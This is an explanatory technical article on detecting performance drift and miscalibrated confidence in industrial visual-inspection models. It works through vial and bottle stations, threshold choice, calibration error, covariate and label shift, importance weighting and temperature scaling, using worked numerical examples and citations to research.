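# Detecting Performance Drift and Low-Confidence Predictions in Industrial Vision Models

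## Inspection models in production and why their accuracy changes

Automated visual inspection uses cameras and software to check manufactured parts for defects. Human inspectors still do much of this work. Early inspection software followed rules that engineers had to rewrite whenever the product or process changed. Many lines now use a neural network, which learns from example images instead. Engineers test the network before deployment, normally on images from one camera under one set of lights. Later changes on the line, such as dimming lamps or altered materials from suppliers, can affect how often the model is wrong. Performance drift is a change in a deployed model's error rates over time. It doesn't trigger an alarm by itself, because the network outputs a number for any image it receives.

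### One part through the station

*Integration of deep generative Anomaly Detection algorithm in high-speed industrial line* (Ferrari, Zanarini and colleagues, 2026) describes a station that checks strips of five liquid-filled plastic vials. A machine of this type usually stands between the filler and the packaging. It grips a strip from the conveyor, carries it into a rotating carousel and photographs it. Software takes three frames and divides the image of each vial into four regions, which makes 60 small greyscale images per strip.

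The model has learned to reconstruct images of good vials, so it reconstructs a burn or a stuck particle inaccurately. The score for each small image measures how far the reconstruction differs from the original. Each of the four regions has its own threshold, between 0.016 and 0.047. If any of the 60 images scores above its threshold, the machine rejects the whole strip. The whole process must finish within half a second.

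An inspection model's accuracy depends on the lighting as well as the network. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) describes a station on an extractor-hood assembly line with a ring of LEDs around the camera and a polarising lens to reduce glare. Dust on the lens or a weaker LED changes the image, which is the model's only input.

Ferrari and colleagues collected their training images from 782 good strips on a laboratory replica of the station. On the real machine, the liquid sloshes more before it reaches the camera. In their experience with earlier machines, this makes no difference. They may well be right, but every installation depends on a few judgements like this.

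### Classifiers and anomaly detectors

A classifier learns from labelled images of good and defective parts. *Active Learning and Novel Model Calibration Measurements for Automated Visual Inspection* (Rožanec, Bizjak and colleagues, 2022) describes one that sorts the logos printed on Philips shavers into good prints, double prints and interrupted prints. Such a model gives each class a number between zero and one, and the numbers add up to one. The largest is the confidence score.

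An anomaly detector is trained only on good parts. The vial model is an anomaly detector that works by redrawing its input. Another common type stores embeddings of good parts, which are the lists of numbers a network uses to represent images internally, and measures how far a new image is from the nearest stored ones. Both types output an anomaly score, which is a distance or a similar measure. Someone must choose a threshold before a score such as 0.03 can be used to pass or reject a part.

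Plants often choose anomaly detectors because they have few images of defects. In *Beyond Academic Benchmarks*, a study from the car-parts supplier Valeo and the chipmaker Intel, Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues (2025) point out that defects are rare and that companies dislike sharing images of them. A real production line can produce more than 20 types of defect, while most recent public datasets contain four or five. On one set of production images, two models trained on 1,000 defective parts ranked parts only about as well as the best detector trained on none.

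### Error rates and the threshold

An inspection system can make two kinds of error, passing a defective part or rejecting a good one (Severn, Steiner and MacKay, 2016, *Assessing Binary Measurement Systems*). The miss rate is the share of defective parts that the model passes, and the false reject rate is the share of good parts that it rejects. Missed defects reach customers, while false rejects waste good product. Too many false rejects also reduce operators' confidence in the system, according to *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (2026).

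Both rates depend on the operating threshold, the score above which the station rejects a part. Researchers comparing models usually prefer AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen defective part scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance.

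An invented example shows what this figure leaves out. A station inspects 100 good parts and ten defective ones, and rejects anything that scores above 25. Of the good parts, 60 score 10, 36 score 20 and four score 30. Of the defective parts, one scores 20, three score 30 and six score 40. Then something about the images changes, and the scores either all rise by 10 or all fall by 10, while the threshold stays at 25.

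| | Good: passed / rejected | Defective: passed / rejected | False reject rate | Miss rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At validation | 96 / 4 | 1 / 9 | 4% | 10% | 0.972 |
| All scores 10 higher | 60 / 40 | 0 / 10 | 40% | 0% | 0.972 |
| All scores 10 lower | 100 / 0 | 4 / 6 | 0% | 40% | 0.972 |

AUROC stays the same because the order of the parts stays the same. The station has nonetheless become useless in one case and dangerous in the other. (If an engineer pools the parts from the first two rows, AUROC does fall, to 0.949, because some good parts from the second row now outscore defective parts from the first. So it matters whether a study computes AUROC within each condition or across them.)

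*Robust Fault Detection in Mechanical Multimodal Time Series via Self-Supervised Cross-Modal Reconstruction* (2026) reports a similar effect in real data, though from machine sensors rather than cameras. Its detector ranked faults well under operating conditions absent from its training, but the scores of healthy machines shifted, so the paper proposes a threshold that adjusts to those scores. For images, there is some evidence that ranking can hold up when lighting changes. Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues (2025) published inspection images with deliberate lighting changes in *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset*, and *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) computed AUROC separately for each lighting condition in that dataset. AUROC was about a point higher under overexposure than under regular lighting, but another lighting change lowered it by five points for one version of the model. Each comparison used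 only four to 12 defect-free images, so the individual figures are noisy.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still have a poor threshold, even when nothing has shifted. Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, tested detectors on screen-printed parts from a factory. One had an average AUROC of 0.974 over all defect types but caught only 70.7% of the small point defects. Deng repeated the test three times, each time drawing different good parts to build the detector and set its threshold. AUROC varied by about 0.006, while the share of point defects caught ranged from 45.5% to 87.9%.

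Baitieva and colleagues measure the share of good parts a model can pass while missing no more than 2% of the defective ones. On the production images mentioned above, PatchCore, a widely used detector, had an AUROC of 0.88 and passed 16.5% of the good parts at that limit. A plant using the same limit would send more than four in five good parts to manual inspection or scrap.

Good parts are plentiful, so engineers can set the threshold from them alone. Deng's method uses the scores of a sample of good parts to pick a threshold that, with 95% confidence, keeps the false reject rate under a chosen limit. For a 1% limit, the sample needs at least 299 parts. Even the highest score in the sample is too low a threshold if every sampled part came from the lowest-scoring 99% of production, and 299 is the smallest sample size for which the probability of this (0.99^299) is below 5%. The calculation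 assumes that the distribution of good parts' scores stays the same, and Deng states that the guarantee does not extend to shifted data. The guarantee also covers only false rejects, not misses.

### Confidence and calibration

Engineers can read a classifier's confidence score as the probability that its prediction is correct only if the model is calibrated. *Trimming the Risk* (Abbassi, Ben Braiek and colleagues, 2024), a study of two inspection systems, gives the usual definition, under which 80% of the predictions that a calibrated model makes with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. Many models are not calibrated, and modern neural networks tend to be overconfident. Engineers can correct the scores afterwards with a set of labelled images, but the correction is fitted to those images and may not hold for others.

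The usual measure of the problem is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts predictions into groups with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Suppose a classifier has made 1,000 predictions:

| Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
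| 200 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.044, so the model's confidence differs from its accuracy by 4.4 percentage points on average.

Rožanec and colleagues list some known faults of this measure, including that a few groups often hold most of the data. In inspection, this can hide a failure to detect defects. If 1% of parts are defective, a model that calls every part good with a confidence of 0.99 has an ECE of zero but misses every defective part. A low ECE is therefore little reassurance on a line where nearly every part is good, unless somebody has checked the defective parts separately.

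### What changes on a line

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it now receives. When it develops over time in a deployed system, it is called drift. *Distribution Shift*, a documentation page for the dataset-checking library DataEval, classifies shifts by which probabilities have changed. Below, X is the image and Y is its correct label.

In covariate shift, the mix of images, P(X), changes, while the correct label for any given image, P(Y|X), stays the same. The standard factory example is an ageing lamp, which makes every image a little darker without changing which parts are good. An anomaly detector may then give good parts higher anomaly scores because they no longer resemble the ones it learned from (second row of the first table). In *Renormaly*, Cao, Nghiem and colleagues (2026) trace much of the performance loss under changed imaging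 conditions to the detector's outdated representation of good parts.

Label shift is a change in the proportions of the classes, P(Y), while each class looks the same as before. Suppose a worse batch of material raises the share of defective parts from 1% to 5%, but the kinds of defect stay the same. The miss rate should not change. But if it is 10%, the number of defective parts that leave the plant rises from 10 to 50 per 10,000 inspected.

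Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), which means the correct label for the same image can change. For example, a customer might revise the quality standard so that a faint print that was once acceptable now counts as a defect. The images and the model's answers stay the same, but some of those answers are now wrong.

Real events mix these types, as DataEval also notes. The bad batch may have a duller surface as well as more cracks. The lamp may get so dim that a scratch no longer shows, and then the image no longer determines the correct label. Some shifts do no harm, such as a slight darkening of the images that leaves the model's decisions unchanged.

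A previously unseen type of defect is harder to categorize. Formally, it is closest to covariate shift, because the mix of images has changed but an inspector would always have called the new ones defective. However, a dim lamp alters every image, while a new defect affects perhaps a few parts per thousand. It is not concept shift, because the standard for defects has not changed, or label shift, which requires defective parts to look the same as before. If the classifier names defects by type, the correct class is also missing from its list.

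Banf and Steinhagen (2022), in *Who supervises the supervisor?*, tested how classifiers handle images of unfamiliar kinds of metal surface. In each of five experiments, one kind of surface represented good parts and another represented defective ones. The classifiers labeled between 31% and 65% of the images of unseen kinds as good. An anomaly detector has an advantage here because it doesn't rely on examples of defects, but it can detect a new defect only if the defect looks unusual. Baitieva and colleagues note that a missing component is difficult for such models because they have to detect that something normal is absent.

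### Why the true error rates are hard to know

These changes in accuracy would not be much of a problem if the plant knew the real condition of every part, because it could count the model's errors. Abbassi and colleagues, whose two classifiers both did markedly worse in production than in validation, observe that the true labels needed to track such a decline are scarce.

Reference tests can be impractical. Severn and colleagues mention some that destroy the part and others that are slow or expensive. Their worked example uses realistic but constructed data for an automatic gauge that checks 72 characteristics of a camshaft. In the example, 500 camshafts each go through the gauge five times. Without an independent check on any of them, the estimated miss rate was 6.6%, with a standard error of 6.9 percentage points, so the true rate could be close to zero or high enough to be a serious problem.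 Human inspectors are an imperfect reference too. Baitieva and colleagues cite work in which inspectors missed up to 25% of certain defect types.

The labels that do arrive also come mostly from rejected parts. At the error rates in the first row of the first table, a station that inspects 10,000 parts, 1% of them defective, rejects 486, of which 396 are good. Anyone who checks the reject bin will discover this within a day. The ten missed defects are among the 9,514 passed parts, which hardly anyone checks. A random sample of 1,000 passed parts would contain about one missed defect, or about two if the miss rate doubled. Without such sampling, the plant learns of a missed defect when a customer complains, possibly months later.

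Active learning, in which people label only the images the model is least sure about, leaves the same gap. Rožanec and colleagues warn that defective parts the model has passed as good may never be labelled. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) discusses the problem for machine learning in general: without labels for a group of cases, nobody can assess how accurate people or machines are on it.

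A monitor can compare incoming images with a reference set, meaning stored data from a period when the line was known to be running well. It can also track the model's outputs, such as its scores and the share of parts it rejects, or use verified outcomes, where someone has established what the part really was. Banf and Steinhagen describe the first two methods as stand-ins for accuracy when labels are missing, and each has a weakness. According to DataEval, tests on images will flag a lighting change that has no effect on the predictions, while tests on confidence do not flag such a change but miss cases where the model is confident and wrong. The dimming lamp should show up in the images and the bad batch in the reject rate, but the revised quality standard shows up in neither. To detect that change, the plant needs verified outcomes or someone to tell the engineers about it.

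## What can be known about accuracy without labels

A plant with no verified outcomes for its new parts still has the labelled validation images, the new images, and the model's prediction for each one. In general, an engineer cannot work out the model's current accuracy from these data, however many images the plant collects. It becomes possible if the engineer can assume something about how the data changed, but the engineer usually cannot confirm that assumption from the same data.

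### A bright band on 1,000 bottles

Suppose a station inspects glass bottles, and one morning a bright band appears in every image. None of the validation images had one. The model passes 970 of the next 1,000 bottles and rejects 30.

The band may be glare from a lamp that somebody knocked while cleaning, in which case all 1,000 bottles are good if they have no other faults. Or it may be a moulding flaw, which makes all 1,000 defective. In this example, the band looks the same either way.

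| | Band is glare | Band is a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Passed / rejected | 970 / 30 | 970 / 30 |
| Average confidence | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Correct decisions | 970 | 30 |
| Accuracy | 97% | 3% |

Any calculation that uses only the images and the model's outputs gives the same result in both columns, because those inputs are the same. An estimate of 97% is correct if the band is glare but 94 points too high if it is a flaw. An estimate of 50% is off by 47 points in either case.

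Glass inspection systems can confuse reflections with defects. According to *Machine Learning in Industrial Quality Control of Glass Bottle Prints* (2024), reflections are unavoidable when an external lamp lights a bottle, and they interfere with the plant's existing system, which counts the pixels that differ from a reference image. *The Automated Inspection of Opaque Liquid Vaccines* (2020) reports that reflections in vaccine vials often pass for anomalies in the liquid. Conversely, *Reliable Shear Edge Detection in High-Speed Glass Bottle Inspection*, by the camera maker Basler, describes a real bottle defect that is easy to mistake for a reflection from the thread. Basler recommends lighting the bottle from several angles. This can work because glare moves with the lamp while a flaw in the glass stays in place, but it adds information that the original 1,000 images lacked.

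### The general result

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved that the bottle problem is general. They give the engineer more than any plant has: complete knowledge of the old data, labels included, and complete knowledge of which new images occur and how often. The accuracy on the new data is then

accuracy = average over new images of P_new(Y = the model's answer | X).

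The engineer has the new images and the model's predictions, but doesn't know P_new(Y|X), the probability of each label given a new image. If an assumption leaves only one possible P_new(Y|X), the engineer can calculate any model's accuracy on those images.

Accuracy is identifiable for classifiers in general only if the assumptions and the data together fix P_new(Y|X). If they don't, at least two versions of P_new(Y|X), A and B, fit everything the engineer knows but disagree about some images that occur. A classifier could call an image good wherever A makes a defect more likely than B does, and defective wherever A makes a defect less likely. It would be more likely to be wrong under A than under B on each of these images, so its error rate would be higher under A. The engineer could not tell which of the two error rates is the true one.

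The proof uses a classifier chosen so that its accuracy differs between A and B. A particular model might have the same accuracy under both, for instance if it is wrong about one group of images under A and about an equally large group under B, but a plant can't count on that.

So no single method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift, because the same data produce the same estimate whether A or B is true. More images don't help, since the proof already allows an unlimited supply. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) shows the same obstacle for models that output a list of plausible labels instead of one. Without new labels, a rule that is reliable for each class under both possibilities must give longer lists than necessary under one of them. *Conformal Calibration Transfer* (2026) shows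 that if the rule has to hold under any shift, the lists become nearly useless in the worst case.

The bottle engineer can at least see that something has changed, but a monitor that uses only the inputs can't detect a revised quality standard. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains that any statistic computed from the inputs keeps the same distribution if the inputs do, even if the labels change. Such changes are ordinary in manufacturing. *Novel Anomaly Detection Scenarios and Evaluation Metrics to Address the Ambiguity* (2026) notes that a little dust or a tiny scratch may or may not count as normal, and that the meaning of "normal" can change with the product design.

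The argument so far concerns what could happen, and real shifts may be less harmful. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) gives a reason for some optimism. If every reasonably simple labelling rule that fits the old data implies that the model does well on the new data, then the model probably does well, because otherwise the true rule would have to be very complicated. This principle is sensible, but it doesn't help with the bottles, because "bottles with a band are good" is about as simple a rule as "bottles with a band are defective", and both fit validation images that contain no bands.

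### Covariate shift and importance weighting

Under covariate shift, P(Y|X) stays the same. This assumption fixes P_new(Y|X) for every kind of image in the old data, so the engineer can reuse the old labels. The new error rate is a sum over images x and labels y:

new error rate = Σ P_new(x) · P(y|x) · [1 if the model is wrong, otherwise 0].

Multiplying and dividing by P_old(x) gives

new error rate = Σ P_old(x) · P(y|x) · w(x) · [1 if the model is wrong, otherwise 0], where w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x).

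The second line is an average over the old labelled images, in which each image counts w(x) times. Statisticians call this importance weighting.

Suppose there are only two kinds of image, with a dark mark and without one, and the model rejects every part with a mark and accepts the rest. In the validation figures from the first section, the model rejected 486 of 10,000 parts, of which 396 were good, and missed ten defective ones. Later, 830 parts in 10,000 have a mark. The weight is 830/486 = 1.708 for marked images and 9,170/9,514 = 0.964 for the others. The 396 false rejects become about 676, and the misses remain at about ten. The estimated error rate, calculated without new labels, rises from 4.1% to 6.9%.

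Importance weighting fails for images outside the old range. No validation image of a bottle had a bright band, so P_old(x) is zero for all 1,000 new images and their weights are undefined. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) gives the example of medical data that contain no women, where no weighting of the men can make up for the missing group. Fang, Lu and colleagues distinguish four cases in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (2023). Ordinary importance weighting works if the old and new ranges match or the old range contains the new one, but not if the new range contains the old one or the two only partly overlap. Their method handles the last two cases using validation data from outside the old range, which for an inspection model would mean new labels.

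A tiny overlap between the labelled and new images is hardly better than none. Suppose a band appears in two of 1,000 labelled images but in half of the new ones. To match the new images, each of the two gets a weight of 0.5/0.002 = 250, while each of the other 998 gets about 0.5. If the model was wrong about one of the two, that adds 25 percentage points to the estimated error rate. By the usual formula, (Σw)²/Σw², the 1,000 labelled images have an effective sample size of about eight. In a simulation with little overlap, *Mandoline* (2021) found that a weighted estimate could be worse than keeping the old figure.

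Real photographs rarely repeat exactly, so an engineer has to compute weights from a summary of the image, such as its embedding. Garg and colleagues show that the estimate remains valid if the summary contains everything in the image that matters for the label. The covariate shift assumption then has to hold for the summary. If the embedding puts a new flaw in the same place as an old harmless reflection, the estimate will be wrong even though the weights look reasonable.

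Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, show what happens when the assumption is wrong. They studied a model that predicts which customers of a music service will cancel, using tabular data rather than images. In one simulation, customers really did become less active. In another, a software fault recorded zero activity for half of them. Both changes lower the recorded activity. The table gives the average error in estimating the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from zero to one:

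| | Assuming no change | Importance weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Customers less active | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Activity wrongly recorded as zero | 0.09 | 0.16 |

Importance weighting was almost exact in the first simulation and worse than doing nothing in the second.

A camera or lighting problem is the factory equivalent of the recording fault. Suppose most of the dark images at validation showed stained parts, many of them defective. When a lamp dims, clean parts produce dark images too. Importance weighting then gives extra weight to the validation images of stained parts, although stained parts are no more common than before. A dimming lamp therefore counts as covariate shift only if a dark image is as likely to show a defect as it was before.

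### Label shift and the confusion matrix

The opposite assumption is label shift, in which only the class proportions change. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) introduces it with the example of a pneumonia detector. Engineers train the detector when 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, and in January it starts to predict pneumonia in 5% of patients. The problem is to estimate the true rate in January.

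If defective parts look the same as before, the model rejects the same share of them, and likewise for good parts. A table of these shares is called a confusion matrix, and validation provides it:

| | Good part | Defective part |
|---|---|---|
| Model passes | 0.96 | 0.10 |
| Model rejects | 0.04 | 0.90 |

Let q be the new share of defective parts. The model rejects 90% of those and 4% of the rest, so

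reject rate = 0.90q + 0.04(1 − q).

If the plant observes a reject rate of 8.3%, then q = (0.083 − 0.04) / (0.90 − 0.04) = 0.05. The share of defective parts has risen from 1% to 5%, as with the bad batch of material in the first section. With more than two classes, there is one such equation for each answer the model can give, and the engineer solves them together by inverting the matrix. This works even if the model is inaccurate or uncalibrated, as long as its answers differ enough between classes for the equations to have a single solution, which the engineer can check before deployment.

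The estimate can be very sensitive to small errors, though. If a poor model rejects 50% of defective parts and 40% of good ones, the divisor is 0.10 instead of 0.86, and a one-point error in the reject rate becomes a ten-point error in q. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) gives the same warning about inverting the matrix. When defects are rare, small errors matter even for a good model. The reject rate at validation was 4.86%, so if the engineer had measured the false reject rate as 5% rather than 4%, the formula would give a negative share of defective parts.

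The method fails when a new type of defect appears, because the matrix has no column for it. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) states that it is impossible to reason properly about a class absent from the old data.

Label shift and covariate shift give different answers for the same data. Each of the last three rows below has 830 marked images and 830 rejections per 10,000 parts:

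| | Rejected: good / defective | Missed defects | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At validation | 396 / 90 | 10 | 4.1% |
| Label shift | 380 / 450 | 50 | 4.3% |
| Covariate shift | 676 / 154 | 10 | 6.9% |
| Lighting fault that puts marks on images of good parts | 740 / 90 | 10 | 7.5% |

Garg and colleagues prove a version of this using two overlapping bell curves. In their example, the two assumptions imply different error rates for every classifier, so no method can estimate the error rate correctly under both.

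Which assumption is more plausible depends on what happened at the plant. Lipton and colleagues cite the observation that label shift suits problems where the label causes the data, as a disease causes symptoms. Defects cause marks in images, so label shift seems a natural choice for a bad batch of material photographed under unchanged lights, but a poor one after somebody has moved a lamp. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, call both assumptions unverifiable and often unrealistic. They are at least unverifiable from the unlabelled data. In this example, checking the parts in the reject bin would rule out two of the three explanations, because it would show whether about 450, 154 or 90 parts per 10,000 inspected were defective, but checking them means labelling them.

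### When average confidence equals accuracy

If a classifier is calibrated on the new data, there is a much simpler method. Among predictions with confidence s, a share s is correct. Averaging over all predictions gives

accuracy = average of P(correct | confidence = s) = average of s,

which is the mean confidence. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, proved that, under certain assumptions, mean confidence is an unbiased estimate of a model's performance and approaches the true value as the data grow. In their tests with synthetic covariate shift, it often beat more complicated methods for two-class models, but which method did best depended heavily on the case.

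Mean confidence can equal accuracy with slightly less than full calibration, because errors in opposite directions cancel. In the first section's example of 1,000 predictions, mean confidence is 0.916 and accuracy is 0.892. This gap of 2.4 points is smaller than the ECE of 4.4 points because the least confident group was more accurate than its scores indicated, which offset some of the overconfidence elsewhere.

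Rosenfeld and Garg point out that nobody can identify a model's calibration on new data without labels. Labels are needed to check whether predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, just as they are needed to measure accuracy. The bottle model's average confidence of 0.96 nearly matches its accuracy if the band is glare, but exceeds it by 93 points if the band is a flaw. Good calibration at validation does not guarantee it on new data, since models often lose calibration under covariate shift, according to *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026).

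An engineer can estimate calibration error on new data by assuming label shift and reweighting the old labelled data, as Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2023) do in *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels*. This replaces one unverified assumption with another, but may be worthwhile if the plant has good reason to expect label shift. Other estimators have similar conditions. Garg and colleagues' average thresholded confidence counts the predictions above a confidence threshold, and depends on the old threshold still being right for the new data.

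None of this applies directly to an anomaly detector, whose scores are not probabilities.

### Harmful and harmless shifts

A plant may not need to know the exact accuracy. It may be enough to know whether a change has done any damage. Podkopaev and Ramdas define a shift as harmful if

new risk > old risk + tolerance,

where risk is the average cost of the model's errors and the plant chooses the tolerance in advance. Any other shift is harmless, however large it is. In one of their illustrations the share of one class falls from 70% to 30%, but the classes lie so far apart that a model which separated them before still does.

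Whether a shift is harmful depends on which errors the plant counts. In the table of marked parts, label shift raises the overall error rate only from 4.1% to 4.3%, which is harmless if the tolerance is one percentage point. But missed defects rise from 10 to 50, which a customer would call harmful. For inspection, it makes sense to set separate limits for missed defects and false rejects.

A test on images alone cannot separate harmful from harmless shifts, for the same reason that it cannot measure accuracy. It compares new images with old ones, and the bottle images are identical whether the band is glare or a flaw, so the test gives the same result in both cases. Making the test more sensitive only produces more alarms about harmless changes. The size of a change doesn't show whether it is harmful either. A slight haze can hide a hairline crack, while a new background colour may change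 every pixel without affecting any decisions.

Some methods look for signs of harm in the model's behaviour instead. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) developed one for models of tabular data. It briefly retrains part of the model to contradict its own predictions on the new data while staying correct on some old labelled examples. If this is unusually easy, the method raises an alarm, on the theory that the model was unsure of those predictions. The researchers prove that the signal appears under sufficiently severe shifts, but the proof's condition did not hold at the shift levels they tested on any of ten datasets. At those levels they rely on measurements, which mostly supported the idea. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) replaces the true errors with estimated ones and sets its alarm threshold to allow for imperfect estimates.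 Both methods may work well when harmful shifts also make the model visibly uncertain, but they can't tell a moulding flaw from glare if the model gives the same outputs for both.

If the plant has labels for some of the new parts, it no longer needs the assumptions about the type of shift. Podkopaev and Ramdas propose a monitor that uses these labels to calculate a lower bound on the new risk. It raises an alarm when this bound exceeds an upper bound on the old risk plus the tolerance. Their method caps the probability that the monitor ever gives a false alarm, even if engineers check it after every part.

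The labelled sample can be fairly small, because it only has to correct the model's bias. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) subtracts the model's average error on the labelled sample from its average prediction over all the data. Suppose an inspector examines 50 of the 1,000 bottles at random and finds that all 50 are defective, though the model rejected only two of them. The model's estimate for the sample is then 4%, which is 96 points too low. Adding 96 points to its overall figure of 3% gives 99%. If the inspector knows that every band has the same cause, examining one bottle is enough.

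## Tests of whether confidence scores stay calibrated under shift

A plant needs labels to tell whether its classifier is still calibrated on new images. Researchers test this in experiments where every image is labeled. They calibrate a classifier on images from one source, run it on images from another, and compare confidence with accuracy on both. Calibration usually gets worse on the new images, by an amount that depends heavily on the images and on how the model was trained. Very little of the evidence comes from factories.

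### From logits to confidence

The last layer of a classifier gives each class a number called a logit, which can be any size. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

confidence in class k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j),

where z_k is the logit of class k and the sum runs over all the classes. Suppose a part gets a logit of 4 for "good" and 1 for "defective". The confidence is e⁴ / (e⁴ + e¹) = 0.95. Logits of 104 and 101 would give the same answer, because only the gap between them matters.

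This formula doesn't measure whether the image resembles the training images. For example, suppose a toy classifier uses only the contrast of the darkest mark on the part. In training, good parts have a contrast of about 1 and defective parts about 3, and the gap between the "defective" and "good" logits is 3 × (contrast − 2). A typical defective part has a gap of 3, which gives a confidence of 95%. If somebody leaves a black glove with a contrast of 6 in front of the camera, the gap is 12, and the classifier classifies the part as defective with a confidence of 99.9994%. No training image looked like this, but confidence keeps rising with distance from the boundary between the classes. Real networks are more complicated, but they usually compute their logits from internal features in much the same way, so an unfamiliar image that produces large feature values can get an extreme confidence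 score.

Training also pushes confidence up. Most classifiers learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for each image is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Raising that probability from 95% to 99% cuts the loss from 0.051 to 0.010, although the prediction was already right. So even when a network classifies every training image correctly, training can still lower the loss by moving the logits further apart. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a further cause that matters mainly under shift. Networks often rely on fine texture and noise as shortcuts, and a change of conditions tends to alter both. When the texture changes, the network may be confidently wrong even though the object is the same.

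### Temperature scaling

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues made overconfidence a standard research topic with *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). According to Dogah's *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026), they found that modern deep networks were substantially more overconfident than earlier ones and proposed the correction that most people still use.

The correction, temperature scaling, divides every logit by the same number T before the softmax. At T = 2, logits of 4 and 1 become 2 and 0.5, and the confidence falls from 95% to 82%. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that as T approaches zero, the top class gets all the probability, and as T grows without limit, every class gets an equal share. An engineer picks the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on labelled validation images. The predicted classes stay the same, because dividing all the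 logits by one positive number doesn't change their order.

After that, T is a constant. Suppose that every validation image has a gap of 3 between its two logits and that the model is right about 82% of them. The best temperature is then about 2. Later the lighting changes and accuracy drops to 70%:

| | Logit gap | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 3 | 95% | 82% | 82% |
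| Later, gap unchanged | 3 | 95% | 82% | 70% |
| Later, gap smaller | 2 | 88% | 73% | 70% |

In the second row the right temperature would be about 3.5, but an engineer would need new labels to find it. In the third row confidence happens to follow accuracy fairly well because the logits moved closer together. Temperature scaling can't produce this match between confidence and accuracy, but the match does occur with real images, which is why confidence is sometimes a useful signal under shift.

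A single temperature may not calibrate a model even when the data hasn't shifted. *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (2023) proves that some models stay miscalibrated even at the best possible temperature, chosen using the true label probabilities. This happens when classes overlap, as good and defective parts do when a scratch is borderline.

Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues studied shift directly in 2019, in *Can you trust your model's uncertainty?* In Dogah's summary, calibration degraded under shift even where accuracy partly held up. Zhang and colleagues give recent figures. The table shows their results for networks trained with the ordinary cross-entropy loss:

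| Test images | Accuracy | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home, familiar image styles | 63.2% | 18.6% | 3.1% |
| Office-Home, a new style | 34.2% | 36.5% | 15.1% |
| Small photographs with added noise, blur and similar damage (Tiny-ImageNet-C) | 24.3% | 25.8% | 36.2% |
| Tissue slides from another hospital | 86.8% | 12.2% | 6.2% |
| Wildlife photographs from other camera sites | 77.5% | 15.0% | 3.6% |
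| Satellite images of other regions | 52.3% | 41.9% | 5.7% |

Office-Home shows the typical pattern, in which temperature scaling reduces calibration error on the new style of image but leaves it about five times as large as on the familiar styles. On the damaged photographs, scaling increased the error, probably because the fitted temperature was below 1, which raises confidence on every image. For a network trained with a loss that discourages high confidence, the error rose from 15.4% to 47.6%. The last three rows support temperature scaling, though. On the satellite images, a single constant removed most of a very large error, so the correction can still be useful under shift.

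### A comparison on eight tasks

*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test so far. Many earlier studies relied on artificially damaged photographs, so this one used shifts that occur naturally or come from different types of image. Half of its eight tasks are medical, and none is industrial inspection.

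| Task | Classes | What differs in the shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Animals in photographs (Living17) | 17 | Sub-types of each class |
| Objects and animals in photographs (Entity30) | 30 | Sub-types of each class |
| Wildlife camera images (iWildCam) | 182 | Location, how common each class is |
| Photographs of objects (DomainNet) | 345 | Clip art, paintings and sketches replace photographs |
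| Breast density in mammograms (EMBED) | 4 | Scanner |
| Disease in chest X-rays | 2 | Scanner, patients, how common disease is |
| Diabetic eye disease | 5 | Camera, country, how common each grade is |
| Tissue slides (CameLyon) | 2 | Staining at other hospitals |

The mammography task is probably the closest to a factory problem, because replacing the scanner resembles replacing a camera on the line. The sketches are much less like the images an inspection model would receive.

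Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models. On each task they used six kinds of network trained from scratch and four or five pretrained ones, each with five training losses. The losses were ordinary cross-entropy and four that discourage overconfidence. Label smoothing lowers the target for the correct class (from 1 to 0.975 in their settings when there are two classes). Entropy regularisation penalises concentrating the probability on one class. A third loss combines these two. Focal loss gives little weight to images the network already classifies with high confidence.

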